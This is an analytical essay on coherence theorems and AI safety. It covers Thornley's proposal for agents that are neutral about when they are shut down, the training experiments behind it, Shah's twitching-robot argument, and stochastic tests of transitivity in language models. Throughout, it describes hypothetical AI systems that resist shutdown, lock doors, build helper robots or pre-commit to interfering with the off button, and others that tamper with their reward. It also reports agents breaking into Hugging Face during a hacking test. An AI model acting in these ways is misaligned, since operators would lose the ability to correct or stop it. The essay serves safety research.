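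The counterexample also does not show that advanced AI systems will have preferential gaps. In the discussion of his essay, Thornley accepted that someone trying to build the most powerful agent possible, without understanding precisely how it worked, might well end up with something close to an expected-utility maximiser. He was disputing a different claim, that an agent which starts with preferential gaps will probably lose them because the theorems and money pumps give it a reason to.

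## An agent built to have no preference about when it is shut down

Omohundro's chess program has a reason to stop people switching it off, because it can't win games while it is off. Thornley, who argued that an agent can keep its preferential gaps without pursuing dominated strategies, wants to use such gaps to remove that reason. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), he proposes training agents to have preferences between courses of events in which they are shut down at the same time, but not between those in which they are shut down at different times. If his argument is right, such an agent would not give up anything to delay or hasten its shutdown.

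### Why complete preferences get in the way

A "trajectory", in Thornley's terminology, is a course of events that ends in shutdown. Suppose a robot prefers more paperclips to fewer, and its designers don't want it to care how long a trajectory is. They might start by making it indifferent between a short trajectory and a long one that each produce 5 paperclips.

| Choice | Complete preferences | Gaps between different lengths |
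|---|---|---|
| Short run with 6, or short run with 5 | prefers 6 | prefers 6 |
| Short run with 5, or long run with 5 | indifferent | no preference |
| Short run with 6, or long run with 5 | prefers the short run | no preference |
| Short run with 5, or long run with 6 | prefers the long run | no preference |

In the middle column, the last two rows follow by transitivity. The robot is indifferent between a shorter and a longer run only when both produce the same number of paperclips. It can usually make more paperclips in more time, so it will usually prefer the longer run. The designers could remove these preferences only by making it indifferent between 5 paperclips and 6, which would make it useless. If the robot instead has a preferential gap between the two runs, it still has no preference when a sixth paperclip is added to either one.

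Thornley proved a more general result in 2024. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) summarises it as showing that an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and one that prefers it pressed will try to make them press it. An agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists assumptions behind the result, including transitivity, backward induction, and that the agent cares about tampering with the button only for the effects of doing so. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) points out that this theorem and several similar ones assume complete preferences, so they don't apply to an agent whose preferences have gaps.

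### From a gap to a refusal to pay

Thornley defines preferences by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. So if the robot had no preference between a short run and a long one, and could choose between them, it would sometimes choose the long one and resist shutdown.

Thornley answers that a competent agent never faces this choice. It can't be certain when its operators will shut it down, so whatever it does, every length has some probability. In his example, the robot can allow shutdown or spend a paperclip's worth of effort on resisting:

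| | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Chance that it is late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

A robot that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. Thornley's robot allows it, because doing so gives the robot one more paperclip whether shutdown is early or late, and the robot doesn't care how likely each is. Thornley calls this neutrality, meaning that the agent never gives up anything it values to shift probability from one shutdown time to another.

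To derive neutrality from preferential gaps, he needs the premise that an agent won't pay to change the chances of outcomes if it has no preference between them. In his example, a customer wins a free ice cream, and a spin of a wheel decides the flavour. If she has no preference between any of the flavours, she won't pay the seller a dollar to bias the wheel.

The robot reasons case by case, as the smoker did when she ignored the effect of smoking on how long she would live. Her reasoning fails because she prefers a long life without smoking to a short life with it. But the robot has no preference between a long run with 2 paperclips and a short run with 1, so it can reason this way without working against its own preferences.

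Neutrality doesn't settle cases where one option is better if shutdown is early and another is better if it is late. With some further conditions, including transitivity and a weak form of independence, Thornley derives a rule for these cases. The agent works out an option's expected utility separately for each length, and adds the results without weighting them by probability:

V(X) = u₁(X₁) + u₂(X₂) + … + uₙ(Xₙ)

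Here X₁ is what option X gives if the run has the first length, and so on. Suppose an agent can either add $1 to its user's bank account now or make an investment that adds $3 later, provided the agent is still running. Adding the money now gives $1 for each length, a total of 2. Investing gives nothing if shutdown is early and $3 if it is late, a total of 3, so the agent invests. It behaves like an expected-utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when shutdown happens.

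### What the rule costs

An agent that ignores the chance of shutdown can be reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and it will earn another $100 if its operators leave it running. They will almost certainly leave it running if it works honestly and shut it down if it steals. Stealing gives the agent a dollar more whether or not it is shut down, so it steals, and makes its user $3 on average instead of $100. Thornley replies that the operators can then shut it down and retrain it to avoid theft, because it won't resist.

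The rule also allows resistance in some cases. Suppose the robot would take surviving an attempt to resist as evidence of its power, and would then expect to make 10 paperclips in a long run instead of 2. Resisting would then have a total of 10, against 4 for allowing shutdown. Thornley answers that surviving with almost no effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the robot would prefer a token attempt, which in his example raises its chance of a long run only from 0.1 to 0.1001. His answer depends on what the robot would count as evidence, which its designers may not be able to control.

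Although this agent has preferential gaps, it can rank any two options that give some chance to the same set of lengths. If competent agents face only such options, as Thornley argues, its preferences are complete over every choice it will actually meet. It still isn't an expected-utility maximiser, because it violates independence. Thornley shows this with three lotteries:

| Lottery | Early shutdown | Late shutdown |
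|---|---|---|
| X | 1 paperclip, with probability 0.8 | 6 paperclips, with probability 0.2 |
| Y | 1 paperclip, with probability 0.2 | 5 paperclips, with probability 0.8 |
| Z | never | 1 paperclip, for certain |

The agent prefers X to Y, because X gives it more paperclips if shutdown is late and the same number if shutdown is early. Suppose a coin toss decides whether it gets Z or the lottery it has chosen. If it chose X, most late shutdowns come from Z, and the agent makes an average of about 1.8 paperclips when shutdown is late. If it chose Y, the average is about 2.8. The agent therefore prefers a coin toss between Y and Z to one between X and Z.

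Before the coin lands, such an agent has a reason to commit itself to an option that it will reject afterwards. Thornley describes an agent that could build a second robot beforehand to resist shutdown on its behalf if the coin brings good news. He expects this to be rare, because building the robot uses resources, and because a neutral agent would choose the method that needs the fewest, even if its operators would notice. But if a method that needed few resources happened to be hard to notice, the agent would have no reason to avoid it. He suggests that it would then mostly commit itself to shutting down after all but the best news.

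Benavoli and colleagues try to solve the shutdown problem by giving up continuity instead. In their model, obeying the shutdown instruction has absolute priority, and the agent's other tasks matter only when they don't conflict with it. The agent must prefer shutting down if the human has asked for it and prefer not shutting down if she hasn't. The drawback, as with an agent that puts survival above money, is that its lower priorities may rarely influence what it does.

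### Training agents to choose at random

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, proposed a way of training agents to have these gaps. The agent moves around a small grid collecting coins, and can press a button that delays shutdown. It plays the same grid many times but can't remember its earlier runs. In run i, a coin of value c earns the reward:

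r = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. Dividing by m makes the best short run and the best long run worth the same, even if the long run has more valuable coins.

The other factor penalises repetition. Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent has chosen the long run in eight of its first ten attempts. Choosing the long run again multiplies its reward by 0.9³, or about 0.73, while choosing the short run multiplies it by 0.9⁻³, or about 1.37. An agent with a memory could alternate between the two. Thornley and colleagues proved that an agent without one does best by choosing each length with equal probability and collecting as much as it can in each case. Their agents learned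 to choose at random and still collect coins, but the experiment used a simple learning method and a single grid.

Cullen and colleagues used two standard learning algorithms to train neural networks on 976 grids, then tested them on 200 new grids. They scored how randomly an agent chose between lengths, from 0 for always choosing the same length to 1 for choosing between two lengths with equal probability. Agents trained with the new reward scored 0.75 and 0.77, while agents rewarded only for coins scored 0.

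The agents trained with the new reward also collected about 74% of the coin value available for the run length they chose, compared with 67% and 64% for the others. The researchers suggest that choosing at random kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely. But this measure doesn't penalise an agent for choosing a short run with few coins, so it doesn't show that these agents collected more coins overall.

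The same team fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written descriptions of such grids. In 1,000 test cases, it chose the best long run 436 times and the best short run 564 times. The long run always offered a more valuable coin, by an amount that varied. An indifferent model would not have kept choosing at random as the difference changed, so the model's behaviour fits a preferential gap better than indifference.

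These tests let the model choose a length directly, whereas Thornley's argument concerns agents that can only change the probability of each length. A June 2026 version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports a test of this second case with two larger models. On 500 prompts, a model could make a long run more likely by accepting a lower score for every length. As with the robot's choice to resist, doing so always raised the expected score.

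| Model | Average probability of paying, before and after training | Prompts on which paying was the likeliest choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62, 0.30 | 59%, 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.42, 0.23 | 53%, 0% |

The models had trained only on choices between definite runs, so this is generalisation. But a neutral agent would never sacrifice anything to influence shutdown, and if operators sampled answers from these models' probabilities, the models would still do so in about a quarter of cases. The Llama model also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so would have raised its score for every run length. It may have learned to avoid influencing shutdown rather than to be neutral about it. The Qwen model favoured influencing shutdown in those cases, as neutrality predicts.

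### A committee with vetoes

Even if training produces a preferential gap, the agent might have a reason to close it. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, initially argued that it would have no such reason. In his essay *Why Subagents?*, he modelled an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee. Each member maximises its own utility function and can veto any swap, so the committee accepts a swap only if every member prefers it. His example was a financial market, which nobody can exploit although it doesn't maximise any single utility function.

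If the woman choosing between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album made decisions like this committee, she would have one member for each of her two utility functions. She would keep whichever item she already had, because one of the members would veto a swap.

Wentworth later changed his mind. He and David Lorell explain why in *Why Not Subagents?*, in which they have to share a pizza and have these utilities:

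| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David receive a few offers to swap their current pizza for one with a random topping, and either can refuse. John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni, but both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

Before any offers arrive, they can sign a contract in which John agrees not to veto switches from mushroom to anchovy, and David agrees not to veto switches from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose that, over many evenings, the contract turns ten mushroom pizzas into anchovy and ten anchovy pizzas into pepperoni. David gains 2 on each of the first ten and loses 1 on each of the second ten, while John loses 1 on each of the first ten and gains 2 on each of the second ten. Both are better off by 10 in total, and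 the number of anchovy pizzas hasn't changed.

If one kind of offer is more common than the other, the contract might benefit only one party. Wentworth and Lorell therefore make each veto lapse with some probability, chosen so that the expected number of anchovy pizzas stays the same and the only overall change is from mushroom to pepperoni.

Wentworth and Lorell claim that this works whenever an agent prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. They show that if an agent has no such set of three options, a utility function can represent its preferences, provided we treat any remaining gaps as indifference. So only a utility maximiser would have no reason to change its preferences. Thornley's robot has such a set, since it prefers a short run with 6 paperclips to a short run with 5, and has no preference between either and a long run with 5. Wentworth and Lorell conclude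 that designers can't rely on incomplete preferences for safety unless they find a way around this argument.

Wentworth and Lorell assume that David and John think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. They acknowledge this assumption and suggest that it could be realistic if a designer or training process shapes the agent's preferences in advance. They also assume that David and John expect the same offers. If David thinks mushroom pizzas will be rare and John thinks they will be common, there may be no probabilities in the contract that both would accept.

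An agent that plans ahead doesn't need a contract to avoid this loss. Suppose it has a mushroom pizza and knows it can swap that for anchovy, and then the anchovy for pepperoni. It has no preference against either swap, so under Dynamic Strong Maximality it may make both. The rule forbids it to keep the mushroom pizza, because one of its plans leads to pepperoni. Petersen, who devised the rule, argues that no commitment could predictably make such an agent better off by its own standards. He asks for an example in which the agent itself strictly prefers to commit, rather than one in which only the members of an imagined committee do.

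### Whether repeated choice fills the gaps

The rule might protect the agent only by gradually making it act as if its preferences were complete. This process is called trammelling, and Petersen defines it as happening when an agent's earlier choices shrink the set of options it may choose.

Petersen argues that trammelling doesn't happen if the agent knows what choices it may face, even if it is uncertain about their outcomes. Following a plan doesn't shrink the set of permissible options, because the other plans were equally permissible when the agent chose. He thinks neutrality requires this, because an agent has no reason to shift probability between outcomes that it considers equally permissible.

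Some trammelling can occur if the agent meets options it didn't foresee, but Petersen argues that this effect is bounded. Suppose the robot turns down a short run with 5 paperclips for a long run with 3, and then someone unexpectedly offers it a short run with 4. It has no preference between the new offer and the long run, but the new offer is worse than the short run it turned down, so the rule makes it keep the long run. If the new offer were a short run with 5 or 6, the robot could still choose either that or the long run. The rule therefore removes only options that are worse than something the agent could have had before.

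Wentworth objected that an agent following Petersen's rule in effect picks complete preferences when it picks its plan. In his view, the rule only moves the completion to the moment when the operators turn the agent on. If the plan is for the shutdown button to stay unpressed, the agent will stop its operators from pressing it. The operators care about what the agent does, so it hardly helps them that the agent could have picked another plan.

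Petersen agrees that preferential gaps and his choice rule don't make an agent safe to shut down without the rest of Thornley's conditions, especially neutrality. A neutral robot that has to choose between allowing and resisting shutdown allows it, rather than picking at random and then defending its choice. It does so because resisting would leave it worse off however long it ran before shutdown. Wentworth's objection therefore succeeds against an agent that can choose when it is shut down and stick to that choice, but not against one that can only change the probabilities of different shutdown times and is neutral about them.

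### Commitments made in advance

Wentworth's other worry is harder to answer. He imagines Thornley's agent as a committee in which one member wants someone to press the button and the other wants it left alone. The members could agree in advance to cause shutdown when it is relatively good for the first member, and to prevent it when continuing is relatively good for the second. This agreement would give the agent a reason to interfere with the button.

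Thornley's account of the robot built before a coin toss leads to much the same behaviour. Adding up utilities for each length already gives the agent complete preferences between the options it will meet, so a contract has no gaps to fill there. But because the agent violates independence, it can still gain by arranging in advance for late shutdowns to coincide with good news. Thornley accepts that Gustafsson's money pump for independence might also give it a reason to change its preferences. He replies that changing them would be difficult and take resources, and that the agent would use the method that takes the fewest, which its operators would probably notice.

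Whether the agent stays neutral therefore depends on how easily it can bind itself or change its own preferences, and on whether its operators can see it doing so. A proof that it avoids dominated strategies doesn't establish either point. Neutrality also depends on what later training rewards. In the grid experiments, the agents rewarded only for coins chose one length almost every time, so similar further training could replace the gap with a preference. The language models were tested on one choice at a time and had no chance to make a commitment before learning something new.

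## A robot that only twitches, and what its utility function predicts

Thornley's robot breaks two of the axioms, completeness and independence. A robot that satisfies all four acts as if it maximised the expectation of some utility function, and most people who make the argument from coherence predict that it will pursue goals, gather resources and protect itself. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argues that this doesn't follow, and one of his examples is a robot that only twitches.

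### Shah's construction

A policy specifies what an agent does in every situation it could reach, given everything that has happened so far. Take any policy, and assign utilities to complete histories of the world:

u(h) = 1 if every action the agent takes in history h follows the policy, and 0 otherwise

An agent that follows the policy gets a utility of 1 however chance events turn out. No history has a utility above 1, so the agent maximises expected utility, whatever the policy is.

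The twitching robot's utility function gives 1 to histories in which the robot always twitches and 0 to all others. The same construction works for an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", or one that follows a randomly generated list of actions. But the function only restates the policy, so we can't use it to predict what the robot will do next unless we already know the policy. An even simpler function gives every history the same number, which makes the agent indifferent between them, so anything it does maximises expected utility.

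The raffle player's choices, by contrast, could have failed to fit any utility function. She could choose between many lotteries over the same three prizes, so if she maximised expected utility, her answer to one question determined her other choices. When the outcomes are complete histories, each choice an agent actually makes is between histories it has never chosen between before, so its earlier choices don't constrain the new one. We could learn more by asking the robot how it would choose between lotteries it will never face, and its answers might violate independence. Shah has accepted that if we know how an agent would choose in such cases, the claim that it maximises expected utility isn't empty.

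Someone might object that a twitching robot isn't intelligent, and that the argument from coherence is only about very intelligent systems. Shah replies that the robot could contain a part that predicts the world extremely accurately but has no effect on its motors. He agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but that is a fact about robot builders and doesn't follow from any theorem about preferences.

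Shah also points out that Omohundro's paper on AI drives defines an artificial intelligence as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world. Omohundro therefore assumed goals rather than deriving them from consistency.

### Paying to travel in a circle

Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) applies similar reasoning to a traveller who pays $50 for each leg of a trip from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, then back to San Francisco. If he cares only about which city he is in and how much money he has, he has wasted $150. But he may care about the whole journey. A utility function that assigns 1 to going round in a circle and 0 to staying at home fits everything he did, and under it he spent the $150 on a trip he wanted.

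Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline hasn't exploited her, because she wanted to spend time in Paris. The discussion of the online post *a confusion about preference orderings* extends this to an agent that pays to go round a cycle forever. If the agent likes the history of the world in which it does this, it is rational under orthodox decision theory.

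Ngo considers whether we could exclude such explanations by making utility depend on world-states, which are snapshots of the world at a single moment. Each state s has a fixed utility u(s). The value of being in a state is its own utility plus the expected value of the best course of action from there:

V(s) = u(s) + max E[V(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions available in s. Suppose the traveller gets a fixed utility from each day he spends in a city. If he keeps going round the three cities, his average daily utility is their average minus the cost of the fares. He would do better in the long run by staying in his favourite city, so no utility function of this kind fits a traveller who goes round forever.

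This restriction makes it possible for behaviour to be inconsistent, but it also excludes some ordinary goals. Ngo's example is an author who wants at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. No snapshot of the world shows whether she has succeeded, since records of earlier readers may be missing or false. Similarly, a musician who wants to play a whole song won't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing he has played the rest.

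If we take the restriction literally, it also doesn't exclude the circular trip. The traveller never returns to exactly the same state, because he is slightly older and remembers the journey. If he can care about either difference, his choices are consistent again. To rule out the trip, we have to treat states as the same when they differ only in ways that don't matter, and no coherence theorem specifies which differences those are. Ngo later wrote that he stood by his broad argument but was no longer confident that his two definitions of coherence, one for states and one for whole histories, were useful.

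### Which outcomes count as the same

Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same if rationality requires an agent to be indifferent between them, and as different otherwise. On his view, the job candidate should be indifferent between keeping contract A after refusing some offers and keeping it without having received any, so she can't escape the money pump by treating these as different outcomes.

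This principle relies on a view about what it is rational to care about, and that view is not one of the four axioms. Someone who thinks a rational agent can care about anything, including the exact pattern of its own twitches, will reject the principle. Even if Gustafsson is right, a programmer could build a robot that cares about things it is irrational to care about, so we can't use his principle to predict what a robot will do.

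John Wentworth suggests starting instead with facts about the system we are studying. He replied to Shah that a coherence theorem needs some notion of resources and outcomes, and that every system fits the theorem only if we choose a trivial notion. For example, if we assume that a bacterium needs to save energy and find food, we can make the falsifiable prediction that it won't take a longer route to the same food when a shorter one uses less energy.

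Shah agreed that assumptions like these are often obvious for a particular system and give the theorems content. He objected to arguments that assume only that a system is intelligent, so he and Wentworth disagree less than it first seems. Wentworth's reply supports using coherence theorems to study a bacterium or a trading program once we know what it needs, but it doesn't show what an unknown future system will care about.

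### Future states and whole histories

Byrnes, in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021), contrasts preferences about the state of the world after a course of action with preferences that can depend on anything, including what happens along the way. He returns to Yudkowsky's restaurant customer, who pays to swap pizzas and ends up with the one he started with. The customer has wasted his money if he cares about which pizza he will eat, but not if he doesn't care about pizza and enjoys making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen.

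To see what difference this makes to a prediction, suppose the robot twitches once a minute and a technician will switch it off after ten minutes. If it spends the fifth minute locking the door, it will run for 100 minutes instead. Here are four utility functions it might have:

| Utility function | Keep twitching | Lock the door | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the robot twitches every minute it is on, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | keeps twitching |
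| The same number for every history | 0 | 0 | could do either |
| Total number of twitches | 10 | 99 | locks the door |
| 1 if the robot is still on after an hour, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | locks the door |

A robot with any of these utility functions satisfies all four axioms, and each function is consistent with its twitching for the first four minutes. So we can't predict from the theorem alone whether it will lock the door. We also have to assume that its utility function is like the last two, which give it something to gain by staying on.

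The third function is close to Shah's version of the construction, which gives the agent a point for each action that follows its policy. Someone who had co-written an earlier paper with a similar construction pointed out that such an agent might break its policy once to avoid being stopped, and so earn more points later. The problem doesn't arise if the agent runs forever, as Shah had assumed. But the example shows that a utility function that seems only to describe twitching can give a robot a reason to resist shutdown.

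The total number of twitches depends on the whole history, yet a robot that prefers more total twitches has the same reason to lock the door as one with a preference about a single future moment. So the distinction between states and histories isn't quite the one that matters for danger. A commenter on a related essay argues that coherence arguments still work for preferences about several future moments or a total over time, but start to fail when an agent cares more about its immediate actions than about what they lead to.

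An agent could also have both kinds of preference. Byrnes imagines an AI that scores each plan by how many paperclips it will eventually produce and by whether humans remain in control throughout. The second score can't depend only on the final state, because the AI could take control and give it back at the end. Byrnes says he doesn't know how to make such an AI's concept of human control reliable in unfamiliar situations. He also expects powerful AI systems to care about the distant future, and he expects an AI that cares only about future paperclips to produce more of them than one that also cares about human control.

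### How simple the utility function is

Someone could reply to Shah that his function is artificial, and that we should take a utility function seriously only if it explains behaviour more simply than a description of the behaviour itself. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), grants that Shah's argument is technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Several attempts to measure goal-directedness use simplicity to make this connection.

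A list of the move a strong chess program would make in every position would be enormously long. But if we know the rules of chess and that the program tries to win, we can predict a great deal about its play, including in positions nobody has seen. For the twitching robot, "always twitch" is already a complete description, and turning it into a utility function only makes it longer. A measure of this kind therefore has to compare the length of the utility function with the length of the policy. If it used only the simplicity of the utility function, the twitching robot would count as highly goal-directed.

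Physical limits also rule out most of the policies that Shah's construction applies to. Suppose a robot sees one of ten things every second. After a minute there are 10⁶⁰ possible sequences of observations, far more than there are atoms in the Earth. A robot couldn't store a separate, randomly chosen action for each one. So any real system's policy must have a much shorter description, but that description doesn't have to include a goal, as the twitching robot shows.

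Shah expects that an agent with an explicitly stored utility function would usually pursue goals, because a function that fits in memory must be fairly simple. But this argument relies on an assumption about the agent's internal workings, which we can't infer from its preferences alone.

### Coherence as a pressure

Grace accepts that a perfectly consistent agent could do anything, but she argues that becoming more consistent can still make some kinds of behaviour more likely than others. Shah's argument is only about which behaviour is logically possible, so it does not settle which behaviour to forecast.

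Her argument depends on distinguishing an agent's real preferences from those an observer could attribute to it. Suppose an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and can't attend the morning classes. An observer could say that the program wanted exactly this series of purchases. But if it really wants the user to have a good membership and more money, and has weighted these aims differently in different comparisons, it has a reason to change.

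Grace compares this to two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple are happy to sit there. The other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, so someone watching from outside can't tell them apart, but we expect the second couple to settle their argument eventually and drive off.

Grace describes three ways inconsistency could lead to change: the agent might correct itself, its makers might correct it, or more consistent agents might outcompete it. She thinks an agent that changes for one of these reasons will usually end up with values close to its original ones. If it sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen, it will probably settle on a value in between. It is much less likely to start wanting a particular sequence of trades for its own sake. It will also waste less, and so be more effective at pursuing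 what it already wanted. She concludes that the pressure towards consistency is probably also a pressure towards pursuing goals.

Shah largely accepts this for an agent that already has goals in some weak sense, but says his argument was about an earlier step, from being intelligent to having any goals at all. Grace agrees that the pressure may not affect a system that has nothing like preferences. An inconsistency gives the gym program a reason to change because the program has a goal it is failing to achieve, whereas the twitching robot isn't failing at anything.

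Ngo makes a different objection, that we don't know what it means for a real system to have preferences apart from its behaviour, so we can't say when its real preferences are inconsistent. He compares utility to the health points of a character in a computer game. We could prove that more health points are always better in the game, and real health is clearly related to them in some way, but a doctor couldn't design an artificial liver by trying to give it as many health points as possible. This is a good reason not to treat Grace's argument as precise, but it doesn't justify ignoring the difference between the two couples, which is real even though we have no exact definition of a preference.

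### Whether an inconsistent agent has lost anything

Grace's argument also assumes that an inconsistent agent will regard the outcome of its trades as a loss. After three trades, the job candidate has contract A and $20 less than she started with. She would prefer to have A and the $20, so she seems to have lost. But she also preferred each contract to the one she gave up for it. If she can infer from her preference for the money that the trades were a mistake, perhaps she could equally infer from those preferences that losing $20 was worthwhile.

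Someone who is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2, faces the same problem. She will trade $2 for an apple and then the apple for $1, and can repeat this until she has no money left. If she takes all her indifferences at face value, keeping her money and losing it are equally good to her. Grace says in a footnote that it isn't clear to her that a truly inconsistent agent should want to reform by its own standards, although her argument assumes that it would.

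One answer is that these agents can agree that they have lost money before deciding how to become consistent, because they would still count it as a loss whichever way they chose. The candidate can break her cycle by reversing any one of her three preferences between contracts, and she will still prefer A with the $20 to A without it. Whether the other agent decides that an apple is worth $1 or $2, buying one for $2 and selling it for $1 will look like a mistake.

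This answer works only for some kinds of change. The candidate could also become consistent by ceasing to care about $20, or by starting to value the trades themselves. To rule these out, we also have to assume that her preference for money is more stable than her preferences between contracts. That assumption is plausible for most people, and for an AI system whose makers want it to save them money, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

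### When consistency costs too much

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021; primary author Grace) lists conditions an agent would have to meet to correct an inconsistency in its preferences. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, which could be hard if the inconsistency depends on how all its preferences fit together. The realistic chance of a loss must be large enough to make the problem a priority. The agent must also see the loss as a reason to become consistent, and be able to change its own preferences. AI Impacts concludes that the pressure to become consistent exists but might often be too weak to matter.

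In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Adam Bales (2023) argues against using exploitation to predict that advanced AI will maximise expected utility. According to a summary by Harris, he rejects three claims: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict the behaviour of agents that maximise it. On the first claim, Bales argues that the drawbacks of avoiding exploitation may outweigh the benefits. Agents with preferential gaps are a problem for the second claim, and the twitching robot is a problem for the third.

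Suppose a purchasing program has a circular preference that loses its owner £12 a year. Finding and removing the cycle would cost £500 in computing and staff time. If the owner expects to use the program for ten years, leaving the cycle alone is cheaper. An owner who maximised expected profit would knowingly keep a program that violates transitivity. But if a trader discovered the cycle and started to take £12 a day, the repair would soon be worth the cost. So we have reason to expect small or rarely exploited inconsistencies to survive, but not large ones that other agents keep finding.

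Exact maximisation is usually impossible. A van can make 20 deliveries in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and a computer that checked a billion of these a second would take 77 years. Cleverer methods can find the best route much faster, but nobody has an exact method for decisions that depend on many other people and on events years away. A real system has to approximate, and it may do so differently depending on how someone presents the problem. It could then prefer X to Y in one setting and Y to X in another.

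Yudkowsky may be right that people won't notice a powerful AI's remaining mistakes, but it doesn't follow that such an AI behaves almost like a maximiser of some particular utility function. People might miss its inconsistencies because they are small, or because nobody has compared the choices involved.

### Competition and training

The case for expecting coherence is stronger if something other than the agent removes its inconsistencies. The essay *Agency and Coherence* imagines a population of replicators with random reflexes, each of which turns one local situation into another. Many replicators undo their own work, turning one situation into a second, the second into a third, and the third back into the first. If this takes energy, they will have less left for reproduction than replicators whose reflexes produce useful situations. Selection can remove these inconsistencies without any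 replicator noticing them, so it can work even where Grace's first route fails.

This kind of selection also supplies what the theorem leaves out, because replicators that survive it tend to bring about states in which they have the resources to reproduce.

Training could do something similar. A later critic of Shah's essay argues that reinforcement learning will remove preferences for going round in circles in almost any environment that rewards later outcomes. The critic's evidence includes an attack in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. The critic argues that agents with arbitrary preferences about each small step couldn't have done it.

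The attack is evidence that those agents could coordinate many steps towards a goal. It doesn't show that they have complete preferences or satisfy independence, and an agent with preferential gaps could also have carried it out. Someone replying in the same discussion pointed out that the argument first has to explain why an agent would care about outcomes, because consistency only helps an agent pursue outcomes it already cares about. Reward for later outcomes is a good explanation, but it is a fact about how developers train AI systems, which coherence theorems don't establish.

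The result also depends on what the developers reward. If they gave the traveller a reward each time he completed the circle, training would teach him to keep going round. Thornley and his colleagues used a numerical reward to train agents to choose at random between short and long runs, which fits a preferential gap. So a numerical reward doesn't guarantee that the trained agent will have complete preferences between the options it faces.

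### Reward, utility and what a system pursues

Levine warns that a system's reward and its utility function can differ. The warning is easier to understand if we also distinguish both from what the trained system pursues, which depends on how the system works after training.

Suppose developers reward a cleaning robot for every minute that a camera shows no dirt on the floor. After training, the robot might pursue a clean floor, pursue a clean picture from the camera, or repeat a sweeping pattern that worked in its training house. If that house has nowhere to hide dirt, the robot behaves the same way and earns the same reward in all three cases.

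The developers then move the robot to a house with a large rug. If it pursues a clean floor, it picks up the dirt. If it pursues a clean picture, it may sweep the dirt under the rug. If it only repeats its old pattern, it may keep bumping into the furniture. Some utility function fits its behaviour in each case, but in the last case that function might be no more informative than Shah's function for the twitching robot. We can't tell which kind of robot it is from the reward recorded during training.

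A robot could also pursue the reward itself by trying to take control of the computer that calculates it. Shah attributes this problem to systems that maximise reward however they obtain it, not to expected-utility maximisers in general. He cites an argument by Daniel Dewey that the problem goes away if a system judges a proposed change to its goals by the goals it has before the change. A robot that wanted a clean floor would refuse to reprogram itself to value a high number on a screen, because the change would leave the floor dirty.

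## Tests of transitivity and utility in language models

Developers train a language model, the kind of AI system that chatbots run on, to predict text and then to give answers that people rate highly. They don't write a utility function into it, so if one describes the model's choices, researchers have to find it by studying those choices.

The theorems describe agents with fixed preferences, so an agent either weakly prefers X to Y or it doesn't. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If we ask it ten times whether it prefers X or Y, it may answer "X" seven times and "Y" three times. Before we can test whether its preferences are transitive, we have to define transitivity in terms of the probability of choosing one option over another.

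### Preferences as probabilities

Most of the tests use forced choice. Researchers describe two outcomes, label them A and B, and tell the model to reply with one letter. They usually present each pair in both orders, because many models are biased towards a particular letter or position.

Write p(X, Y) for the probability that the model chooses X over Y. Two versions of transitivity are common, and both apply when p(X, Y) and p(Y, Z) are at least 1/2:

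- **Weak stochastic transitivity:** p(X, Z) is also at least 1/2.
- **Strong stochastic transitivity:** p(X, Z) is at least as large as the larger of p(X, Y) and p(Y, Z).

Suppose a model chooses tea over coffee 80% of the time and coffee over juice 70% of the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires it to choose tea over juice at least half the time, and strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 80%.

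Weak stochastic transitivity is enough for a utility function. A researcher can count the model as weakly preferring X to Y if p(X, Y) is at least 1/2. Weak stochastic transitivity makes this relation transitive. The relation is also always complete, because p(X, Y) and p(Y, X) add up to 1 and so can't both be below 1/2. Completeness therefore follows from the method and is not a finding about the model.

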